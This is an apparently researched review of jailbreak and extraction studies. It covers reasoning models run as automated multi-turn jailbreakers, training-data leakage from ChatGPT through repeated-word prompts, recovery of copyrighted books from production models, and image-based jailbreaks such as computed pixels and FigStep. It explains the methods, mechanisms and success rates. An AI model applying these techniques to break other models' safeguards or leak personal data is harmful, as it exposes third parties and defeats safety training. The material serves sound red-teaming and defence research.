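GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 each scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5. A 5 meant the reply gave detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak.

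The overall success rate was 97.14%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top-scoring reply at some point. The figure is therefore relevant to someone who can choose freely among attackers and targets and needs only one answer, but it does not measure how likely a particular attacker is to break a particular model.

Results vary widely by model. The table shows the four attackers and seven of the nine targets, with confidence intervals from the study's August 2025 preprint.

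| Role | Model | Requests with a top-scoring reply | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 81–95% |
| Attacker | Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 77–93% |
| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 60–81% |
| Attacker | Qwen3 235B | 13% | 7–23% |
| Target | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 81–95% |
| Target | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 60–81% |
| Target | Qwen3 30B | 71% | 60–81% |
| Target | GPT-4o | 61% | 50–72% |
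| Target | o4-mini | 34% | 24–46% |
| Target | Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 23–45% |
| Target | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% | 1–10% |

These rates also count the best of several conversations. An attacker's rate is the share of requests on which it broke at least one of the nine targets, and a target's rate is the share on which at least one of the four attackers broke it. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to two of the 70 requests. Across all targets, such replies made up a small share of all replies, from 2.3% on drugs to 7.9% on cybercrime, partly because much of each conversation only led up to the request.

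The attackers failed or stopped for different reasons. Qwen3 235B often told the target its plan, or confused the roles and tried to prevent a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped once it had succeeded, in some cases because its own safety training led it to withdraw. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

### What the controls show

When the targets received the 70 requests directly, their replies were mostly harmless. DeepSeek-V3 received the maximum harm score most often, on three requests. The conversations clearly led to more harmful replies, though the comparison is not quite even, because each target received each direct request once but faced four ten-round conversations about it. Scores on the direct requests were also a poor predictor of which models would resist in conversation. Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average harm score on direct requests but was by far the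 most resistant in conversation.

In another control, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, acted as the attacker with the same instructions. Only four of 900 replies reached the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that advanced reasoning is essential to the attack, but one model is weak evidence for that. DeepSeek-V3's average harm score as an attacker was 0.89 on a subset of the requests, while Qwen3 235B, which does reason, averaged 0.55 on the full set. GPT-4, also not a reasoning model, had run successful Crescendo attacks in 2024, although Microsoft's program managed the conversation. Reasoning may just let an attacker work without such a program.

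The researchers refined the attackers' instructions through extensive testing, and a brief order to jailbreak the target did not work, although the article describes jailbreaking as now "accessible to non-experts". The attackers mostly used persuasion techniques suggested in the instructions. The study therefore shows that an attack is easy to repeat once someone has written good instructions for it, but provides less evidence that the models could devise one unaided.

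The three judges' scores were consistent overall, but the judges agreed only moderately on exact scores. The researchers also scored 100 randomly chosen replies, and their averages closely matched the judges'. But a random sample of that size would contain only about five top-scoring replies, so it is a weak check on the scores that determine the success rate. Two of the judges were also targets, and one of those two was also an attacker. The researchers could not confirm that all the harmful answers were accurate. They withheld the instructions, requests and conversations from the published article, but offer them to other researchers on request.

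The team tried one defence, which was to add a fixed reminder to every message the target received. The reminder told the target to refuse if the conversation had been moving towards something harmful. When DeepSeek-R1 was the attacker, using ten of the requests, five of 900 replies reached the top harm score. The average score was 0.86, compared with 1.84 for the same attacker in the main experiment. The researchers did not measure how the reminder affected harmless conversations, where it could cause needless refusals. They also considered having other models check every output, but thought this would be too slow and expensive.

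### Do stronger models make stronger attackers?

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of models is better at undermining other models' safety training. Their experiment cannot test this because it did not compare successive generations of attackers. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, which draws on more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets.

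Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. A model's refusals can hide its ability as an attacker. In Chao's experiments, for example, GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker than two smaller open models, probably in part because of its safety training. Panfilov's team therefore removed the refusals from 22 open models before using them as attackers. They ran four attack methods, including PAIR and Crescendo, and counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

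Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to break. What predicted the result for a given pair was the gap between the two scores. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both written as fractions, then

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a typical target, the success rate s followed

logit(s) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

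The table shows the success rates this equation gives for some invented scores.

| Attacker's score | Target scores 40% | Target scores 60% | Target scores 80% | Target scores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 31% | 8% | 2% |
| 80% | 91% | 71% | 31% | 10% |

When the attacker and target have equal scores, the predicted success rate is 31%, whether both models are weak or strong. The rate should therefore stay about the same if attackers and targets improve together, but a model that stays in use while attackers improve should become easier to break. This supports Hagendorff's warning as it applies to older models, but not the idea that safety must decline everywhere, since newer models are also harder to break.

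Four early Llama models, unlike later ones, were much more robust than the curve predicted from their scores. Llama 2 was also known for refusing innocent requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained against attacks. Safety training can therefore protect a model from a much more capable attacker, though it sometimes makes the model less useful to ordinary users.

Academic tests measure jailbreaking skill only indirectly. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social-science subjects such as psychology, which may mean that the better attackers were more persuasive. But stronger models do better on almost every test, so the correlation is weak evidence that social-science skill caused the success. Specialised training can also make up for a lack of general ability. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites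 a 2025 study in which attacker models with only a billion parameters, trained for the task, jailbroke much larger models.

Panfilov and colleagues used their curve to forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models surpass them. They modeled a person as an attacker with a fixed test score of 89.8%. People can carry a discovery from one request to the next, as the researchers acknowledge, but none of the four methods does this.

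*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the attacker's ability matters. Every model tested became less resistant to prompt injection as the attacker became more capable, though the researchers had switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Claude models with automated jailbreak attacks. The attacks succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three, so resistance did not improve with every release. But Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

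Franco's results also show why the verdicts of the judge inside the loop should not be final. A panel of five other models reviewed every success that this judge reported, and at least four had to agree for it to count. In one set of tests, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the reported successes.

### Finding weaknesses before release

Developers can use the same loop to repair a model by training it on the attacks that succeed. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had built to attack its other models. The company trained the attacker and a group of defenders together (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., *GPT-Red*, 2026). The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked. A defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it could not do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and the attacker had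 to find new ones.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of attacks, as Perez and colleagues had also found. Training the attacker against several defenders with different strengths produced more varied attacks.

Most of the training concerned prompt injection, but some covered jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, the reward depended on how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. The researchers threw out attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only required the defender to translate it or make a similar change, because the answer would give the user no new information.

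OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter announcement, compares GPT-Red with human red teamers on prompt injection scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%. Part of the advantage came from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human red teamers when it could not test drafts and did much better when it could. In another experiment, an attacker that saw the result of each attempt beat one that made the same number of independent attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts. Feedback thus seems to have helped more here than in PAIR.

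OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are messages from the user that try to override the developer's instructions. But GPT-Red had also supplied the model's training data. Wallace and colleagues kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole categories of task out of training, and GPT-5.6 resisted these between just over 50% and 89% of the time. A perfect score was not always possible because some of the test cases were ambiguous. The gains extended to unfamiliar attacks, but the 0.05% figure greatly overstates how well the model would do against them. These results also cover only prompt injection, so they don't show how much harder GPT-5.6 became to jailbreak.

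OpenAI says the training did not reduce the model's general abilities. It keeps GPT-Red for internal use because a model this good at finding weaknesses would be useful to attackers. It still employs human red teamers, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. They describe robustness as "far from solved".

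## Repeated words that made ChatGPT release training data

In 2023, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. The request was harmless, unlike the jailbreaks described so far, which all aim at an answer the model should refuse to give. ChatGPT wrote the word several hundred times and then produced other text. Most of it was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from web pages, including a real person's email signature and contact details. The team's paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), concluded that ChatGPT had memorised these passages in training.

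### Two definitions of memorisation

A model has memorised a piece of training text if it stores the text in a form it can reproduce word for word. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France does not count. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memorisation. If Gen(p) is the text a model produces from a prompt p, then

- a training text x is *extractably* memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt p for which Gen(p) = x
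- a training text x that directly follows p in the training data is *discoverably* memorised if Gen(p) = x

Extractable memorisation is the training data an attacker can get a model to reveal. Discoverable memorisation is easier for a developer to measure, because the developer has the training data and can give the model the first half of a passage to check whether it produces the second half.

Earlier studies had found that many models could reproduce about 1% of their training data when prompted with the text that preceded it. Yet the best-known attack, on OpenAI's older GPT-2, had produced only about 600 confirmed passages. Nasr and colleagues suspected that such attacks extracted more training data than researchers could confirm by checking the output by hand with Google.

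The researchers tested this on open models with public training data, using random snippets of Wikipedia as prompts. Each model output between several hundred thousand and several million different memorised sequences. The researchers also had a list of 5,010 discoverably memorised passages for one of the models, GPT-Neo 6B. The random prompts extracted 36% of these, along with another 618 passages that the test for discoverable memorisation had missed.

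### Matching the output to web text

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers built a substitute by merging four public datasets into nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web. They counted output as memorised if a run of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, appeared verbatim in this collection. To choose the threshold, they looked for accidental overlaps in news articles written after one of the largest datasets was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. They also excluded repetitive text such as lists of numbers.

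To search so much text, they built an index of every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the entries are sorted, a program can find a passage by halving the remaining entries at each step. With nine trillion entries, that takes about 43 steps.

A match this long is strong evidence of memorisation, but the method misses many cases. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 pieces of ChatGPT's output and found 150 of them online, while the collection contained only 70. The method also could not confirm anything ChatGPT had learned from private or licensed sources.

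### What $200 bought

ChatGPT had seemed safe when prompted with random snippets of text. Only 0.02% of the tokens in its responses were part of a match with training data, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a similar OpenAI model not trained for conversation. Prompting ChatGPT with repeated words raised its rate about 150-fold, to roughly three times the Instruct model's.

The researchers spent $200 on queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT they attacked, and reported extracting more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same sum. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others included complete poems, computer code and a bitcoin address.

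In the 2023 version, 16.9% of 15,000 outputs contained personal information that also appeared in the web collection. The 2025 version reports 9.5%, counting only phone numbers and email addresses. Both figures are shares of outputs, not the number of people affected, and the researchers mention "dozens of individuals".

Estimating how much ChatGPT had memorised in total is harder. Biologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. If they mark 100 fish, later catch 50 and find marks on 10 of them, they estimate that the lake holds 100 × 50 / 10 = 500 fish. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. The same method underestimates how much a model has memorised, because the model outputs some passages far more often than others and the same few keep turning up.

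Nasr and colleagues therefore used a method known as Good–Turing estimation, which relies on how many items have turned up only once:

chance that the next item is new ≈ items seen exactly once / all items seen, counting repeats

Over 93% of the memorised passages found in ChatGPT's output appeared only once, and 4% appeared twice. If the remaining 3% appeared three times each, the chance that the next memorised passage would be new is about 93 / (93 + 8 + 9), or 85%. The researchers had evidently found only a small part of the text ChatGPT had memorised.

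The researchers repeated this calculation on larger and larger samples and arrived at a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. They considered even this far too low, because the method had needed over 1,000 times as much data to give a stable answer for GPT-Neo 6B. If ChatGPT's output followed the same curve as GPT-Neo's, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. This is a rough guess at the scale, because it is extrapolated from a few megabytes using a different model's curve.

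### Why repetition had this effect

Nasr and colleagues conjectured that a long run of one word may affect the model much like the marker that separates documents in pretraining. Developers join many unrelated documents into one long sequence with this marker between them, so the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. After a long run of one word, the model may similarly ignore the conversation and write as if a new document had begun, as it did in pretraining, before developers trained it to behave as an assistant.

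The researchers had some evidence for this. In the open model LLaMA 7B, the internal representation of a repeated word came to resemble that of the marker that opens a text. In GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, after a few hundred repetitions of a single-token word, the probability that the model would write the word again fell abruptly from 90% to below 0.1%. The model could repeat words of two or three tokens thousands of times, and the researchers could not explain the difference. LLaMA 7B also strayed from the repeated word but released no training data, so the resemblance to the marker is not enough to cause a leak.

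Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the confusion to specific parts of Llama 2 7B. Language models pay far more attention to the first token of a text than to later ones, which seems to help them write fluently. To do this, a model has to recognise which token comes first. Llama 2 does so indirectly:

1. In the first layer, each token gathers information from the tokens before it and, where it can, from tokens other than itself.
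2. The first token has only itself to draw on, and this sets it apart.
3. Soon afterwards, one or two neurons greatly amplify any token marked in this way.
4. Later layers pay the amplified token a great deal of attention.

When a word is repeated many times, each copy draws mostly on identical copies, so the model represents it much like a first token. If five other tokens come before the run and the model gives every token equal weight, those five supply half of the information after five repetitions but only about 1% after 500. Yona and colleagues proved that as the run grows, the model's representation of the last token becomes indistinguishable from that of a single token with nothing before it.

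To test the mechanism, the researchers also switched off the amplifying neurons, which removed most of the abnormal activity. A small edit that stopped those neurons from reacting to later tokens let the model keep repeating a word as asked. The edit changed three models' scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points.

In both accounts, the model treats repeated words as the start of a text. Yona and colleagues explain how this happens and support their explanation with experiments, though only on open models. Some words did not trigger the effect in Llama 2. Nasr's conjecture also offers a reason why a fresh start would undo ChatGPT's training as an assistant. Neither account explains why the text that followed was so often memorised, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. Their main example of a leak, from the open model Pythia-12B, paraphrases a web page and so would not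 pass Nasr's 50-token test.

Most models that drift from repeating a word leak little training data. The 2025 version of Nasr's study found that all 12 open models it tested drifted, but the Pythia and LLaMA models it reports on moved into memorised text in less than 0.14% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drifted in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but the resulting outputs contained text from only 23 training documents.

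ChatGPT may have leaked more because it had memorised more. Nasr and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained it on the same text many times, and in their tests, models trained this way released more of their data. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that just before Llama 2 70B released memorised text, its next-token predictions were very uncertain for several tokens in a row. Other kinds of drift seldom showed such long and strong uncertainty. This pattern may help to predict a leak, but it does not show what causes one.

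### Disclosure and OpenAI's filters

The researchers came across the behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, their summary of the work, they did not realise that the output was training data until they checked it against a public dataset on 31 July. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the customary 90-day disclosure period.

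OpenAI responded by blocking the prompt. In *Bye Bye Bye* (2024), Mark Breitenbach and Adrian Wood of Dropbox report that by the time of publication, OpenAI had begun filtering prompts that repeated a single token. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* describes a new warning that ChatGPT attached to such requests. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* notes that OpenAI's terms did not explicitly forbid repetition, only "automated or programmatic" extraction of data.

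In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found that the filter missed certain repeated sequences of more than one token, which still made the models produce unrelated text. GPT-3.5 produced part of a software manual, and GPT-4 produced a passage from the Book of Genesis. This evidence is somewhat weaker than Nasr's, because the longest match they list with the manual is 43 tokens, and the Bible is so widely copied that almost any model would memorise some of it. Still, OpenAI confirmed that both were leaks of training data. Dropbox reported them on 24 January, and by 29 January the filter blocked those prompts too.

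### Blocking a prompt and removing the memorisation

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* describes the repeated word as an exploit, which in security means a way of using a flaw in a system. The flaw, or vulnerability, was that ChatGPT had memorised a lot of text and could drift away from its training as an assistant. OpenAI's filter stopped the exploit but left the memorised text in the model. Yona and colleagues later found inputs that trigger the same internal malfunction without repeating a word, so a filter for repetition would not catch them.

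In 2023, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages of training data that ChatGPT had released and gave it the beginning of each one. It supplied the next 50 tokens only 3.5% of the time, while the Instruct model did so 75% of the time. This is the usual test for memorisation, and a developer who ran it on ChatGPT alone would have concluded that the model had memorised very little. The researchers therefore recommend also testing a model before it is trained as an assistant.

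Fine-tuning can undo that later training. When Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's own service, the share of its outputs that contained memorised text rose from 0.3% to 23.7%. For GPT-4, the share rose from 1% to 20.5%. They excluded passages from the fine-tuning data, so the text must already have been in the models. They expected fine-tuning attacks to be harder to prevent than repeated-word attacks, because companies sell fine-tuning as a service.

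Developers can try to reduce memorisation itself by removing duplicates from the training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that models are much more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in that data. But Nasr and colleagues estimated that two versions of the open model Pythia 6.9B, one of them trained on data with duplicates removed, had each memorised at least 6.8 million sequences. The version trained without duplicates released memorised text slightly more often, which they attribute to its developers' coarse method of finding duplicates.

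### Whole books

Later studies tested whether models had memorised entire books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 open models using 200 books. Most models had not memorised most books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could reproduce nearly the whole text from the first few words.

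Tests that count only exact copies miss some memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how likely Llama 2 models were to reproduce passages with at most five small changes. For one passage, the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, while the probability of a near copy was 86%. The risk was generally higher for larger models and varied widely between books. The models had memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*.

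Commercial models have safeguards against reciting books, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long passages from four such models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-identical passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, and divided the passages' total length by the book's length. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter book.

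| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main stage | Jailbreak needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

Each figure comes from a single run, with settings chosen to get the most text out of that model, so the figures do not rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and its score does not measure how much of the rest of the book it had memorised.

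Harry Potter was also an extreme case. The researchers tried 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the book. But even a small share can be a lot of text. Grok 3 released 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, about 3,700 words. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and recovered nothing from any of them.

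They informed the companies on 9 September 2025. When the 90 days ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning also makes models reproduce text from copyrighted books word for word, even though they refuse to recite long excerpts when asked directly. The tests covered GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Such results matter in copyright cases. Ahmed and colleagues describe two US rulings that training on books can be fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. In both cases, the court noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the model could reproduce substantial parts of their works. In a case against OpenAI, a German court ruled that memorised text can be an infringing copy even while it is only stored in the model. That decision was under appeal in January 2026.

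### Is this a jailbreak?

In some respects, the repeated-word attack looks more like a software bug than a jailbreak. ChatGPT failed at a harmless task rather than complying with a request it would normally refuse. The attacker also could not choose which training data it released, so the method was of little use for finding a particular person's phone number.

A prompt that defeats a safeguard is a jailbreak even if the request itself is harmless. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, which Nasr and colleagues quote, describes training meant to stop the model from reciting memorised text. If GPT-3.5 had similar training, which OpenAI has not confirmed in detail, the repeated-word prompt was a jailbreak. It harmed third parties whose personal details had ended up in the training data.

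The book experiments show that extraction does not always involve a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused to continue a book until the researchers jailbroke them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued when asked. The difference could matter in court because, as Ahmed and colleagues note, judges may consider how easily a model reproduces a protected work. In the German case, simple prompts had been enough to make the model do so.

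## Images that change what a model does

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys attacks on models that take more than one kind of input. Of the 65 works it compares in detail, 58 involve images or video and nine involve sound.

Attackers use images in three main ways:

- **Computed images.** A program adjusts the pixels until the model's answer changes.
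- **Pictures of text.** The user puts a forbidden request in a picture instead of typing it.
- **Hidden instructions.** Someone else plants commands in an image that the model will read while working for its user.

Attackers usually use computed images and pictures of text as jailbreaks. Hidden instructions are a form of prompt injection, and an attacker can write them as words or encode them in computed pixels.

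### How a picture reaches the language model

A language model replaces each text token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it looks up in a fixed table. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe how open vision-language models commonly turn a picture into similar lists:

1. A vision encoder, trained beforehand on images, summarises the picture as numbers.
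2. A connector converts the summary into lists of the same length as token embeddings.
3. The language model processes these lists together with the embeddings of the user's words.

Image input gives attackers a second way to jailbreak a model, partly because there are far more possible images than texts. In MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, an image takes up as much input space as 32 text tokens. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^128 different texts, while there are about 10^362,507 possible versions of a small colour image. Pixels can also change in tiny steps, so a program can follow the gradient directly instead of swapping whole tokens.

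Safety training can also fail to cover images, which is another case of mismatched generalisation. MiniGPT-4's developers attached a vision encoder to an existing language model and trained only the connector between them. The language model had learned to refuse harmful requests when they were typed, but nobody had trained it to refuse them when they appeared in a picture.

### Why tiny changes can add up

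A computer stores a colour picture as three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each runs from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, researchers often require that

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

With ε = 8/255, no value may move by more than eight steps, or about 3% of the range, which is hard to see.

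A simplified model shows why such changes can matter. Suppose it computes a score by multiplying each brightness value by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative one. The score then rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001, their absolute sizes add up to about 150.5, and changing each value by 8/255 can raise the score by 8/255 × 150.5, or about 4.7. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of a certain answer, a rise from −2 to 2.7 increases that answer's probability from 12% to 94%.

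Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect, because most of them cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, moving each value up or down by ε at random typically shifts the score by only about 0.01. Real models are not linear, but an attacker can use the gradient to estimate how each small change will affect the answer.

A user who wants to jailbreak a model doesn't need the picture to look normal, so in jailbreak studies ε, the limit on how much the image can change, mainly measures how little an attacker has to change. The limit matters more for hidden instructions, where a victim might notice that the image looks odd.

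### Computed images on open models

Carlini and colleagues started with random images and adjusted them until a model began its answer with an abusive phrase of their choice. They succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They set no tight limit on the changes but measured them afterwards, and LLaVA needed the smallest. They call it ten times as vulnerable as the others, though the averages they list differ by a factor of only three to five.

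An answer counted as a success if it contained the chosen word anywhere, so the 100% rate shows control over the model's language, not access to dangerous knowledge. In a separate example, an attacked model gave advice on getting away with murder, but the advice was poor, which the researchers attributed to the model's limited ability.

Earlier attacks, which computed text instead of an image, did much worse. Even when they could change 30 tokens, they made Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4, produce the abusive output at most 8% of the time. To check whether the search methods were missing texts that would work, Carlini and colleagues built tests for an older model, GPT-2, in which they already knew that a successful text existed. The better of two methods found one in only 11% of cases. They conjectured that a stronger search would also break text-only models, and Zou and colleagues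 published such a search the following month.

Qi and colleagues tested whether a single image could jailbreak a model for many different requests. They computed images that made 66 hateful sentences more probable as output, then paired each image with 40 harmful instructions. They collected ten answers per instruction from MiniGPT-4 and read them all. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful.

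| Input added to the instruction | Attacks on social groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26% | 49% | 50% | 20% |
| Computed picture, ε = 16/255 | 62% | 59% | 80% | 50% |
| Computed picture, ε = 32/255 | 70% | 74% | 87% | 73% |
| Computed picture, ε = 64/255 | 78% | 84% | 81% | 53% |
| Computed picture, no limit | 79% | 91% | 84% | 63% |
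| Computed text | 59% | 69% | 24% | 27% |

The 66 sentences contained no instructions for crimes, yet the images made MiniGPT-4 much more likely to give such instructions, so the effect went well beyond repeating the sentences. But MiniGPT-4 was weakly protected to begin with, since it complied with half the requests about violence and crime when given an ordinary picture. The last column is also less reliable than the others because, judging by its percentages, it seems to cover only three requests.

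Optimizing adversarial text with as many tokens as the image took about 12 times as much computation and had less effect. On prompts about violence and crime, the text halved the rate of harmful answers. Qi and colleagues warn that better methods for optimizing text might narrow the gap.

### Why computed images seldom transfer

These attacks need white-box access, so the risk to closed models depends on whether an image made on one model also works on another. Qi and colleagues found that an image made on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic answers from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which contains the same language model, and from 9% to 18% on a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2. Both results are for the strongest of four images for each pair of models, and they measure offensive language rather than compliance with harmful requests.

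A much larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), found almost no transfer. It used more than 40 open models and computed images on single models and on groups of eight. Every image jailbroke the models it was made on, and breaking eight models together took about as many steps as breaking one. But the images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model.

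Jailbreak images did transfer between near-copies of a model. Schaeffer's team had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and helpful the answers were. With one image, answers scored about 88% on the model it was made on. On three models that shared the same starting point but had extra training data, they scored 40% to 60%, compared with about 15% without the attack. An image made using eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as an image made on the target itself, but an outsider rarely has access to that many close relatives of a closed commercial model.

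*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why some attacks transfer between models and others don't. Suppose two models summarise every picture in two numbers and always reach the same verdict. Model A bases its verdict on the first number, and Model B bases its verdict on the second, which holds the same information. Changing the picture affects both verdicts equally, but adding 1 to the first number inside each model changes only Model A's verdict.

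An attack is even less likely to carry over by chance when the models have more internal numbers. If Model B's numbers are a random rotation of Model A's, and each model uses H of them, the effect on B averages about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on A in size. For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to push B's verdict away from the attacker's goal as toward it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that image attacks behave like changes to these internal numbers, because each model's connector translates pictures differently. In support, they found that no two of the models they compared represented pictures similarly just after the connector. When they bypassed the connector and computed changes to the numbers it passes on, the attacks did transfer. Computed text also transferred between vision-language models, though its success on new models ranged from 0% to 100%. The experiments did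 not cover models that process pictures and text together from the start, so the explanation is less certain for them.

Schaeffer and colleagues had stressed that transferable image jailbreaks might still be possible, and a later study found one. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that a single image raised the average success rate on three small commercial models from 20% to 32%. They left the most harmful requests out of that test, so it does not show that the image would unlock seriously dangerous help. On five open models that the researchers had not used to make the image, the average success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 6% to 52%. The 2024 failure was therefore partly due to the methods available at the time.

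### Forbidden requests as pictures of text

An attacker can avoid the problem of transfer by using a picture that people can also read. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) put forbidden requests into pictures of text and sent them with a harmless written message. The method needs only black-box access, and making the pictures takes almost no computation.

The researchers tested 500 questions on ten subjects and judged the answers by hand. They counted a question as a success if any of five attempts worked.

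| Open model | Typed question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

Three of the ten subjects in these averages were legal, financial and health advice, which the models often gave when asked plainly. On the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, the success rate for those three subjects rose from 67% to 96%. For the other seven, including illegal activity and hate speech, it rose from 5% to 77%, which is better evidence of a jailbreak. CogVLM's starting rate was low mainly because the model handled text-only questions badly, not because it was safe. It often replied that the image did not contain the information.

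In a smaller test with 50 questions, FigStep's success depended on both the picture and the wording. Its success rates on three models were 92%, 90% and 82% with the request in the picture, but 60%, 30% and 0% when the researchers typed all the text into the message instead. A picture of the plain question, with a message asking the model to answer it, succeeded at most 26% of the time.

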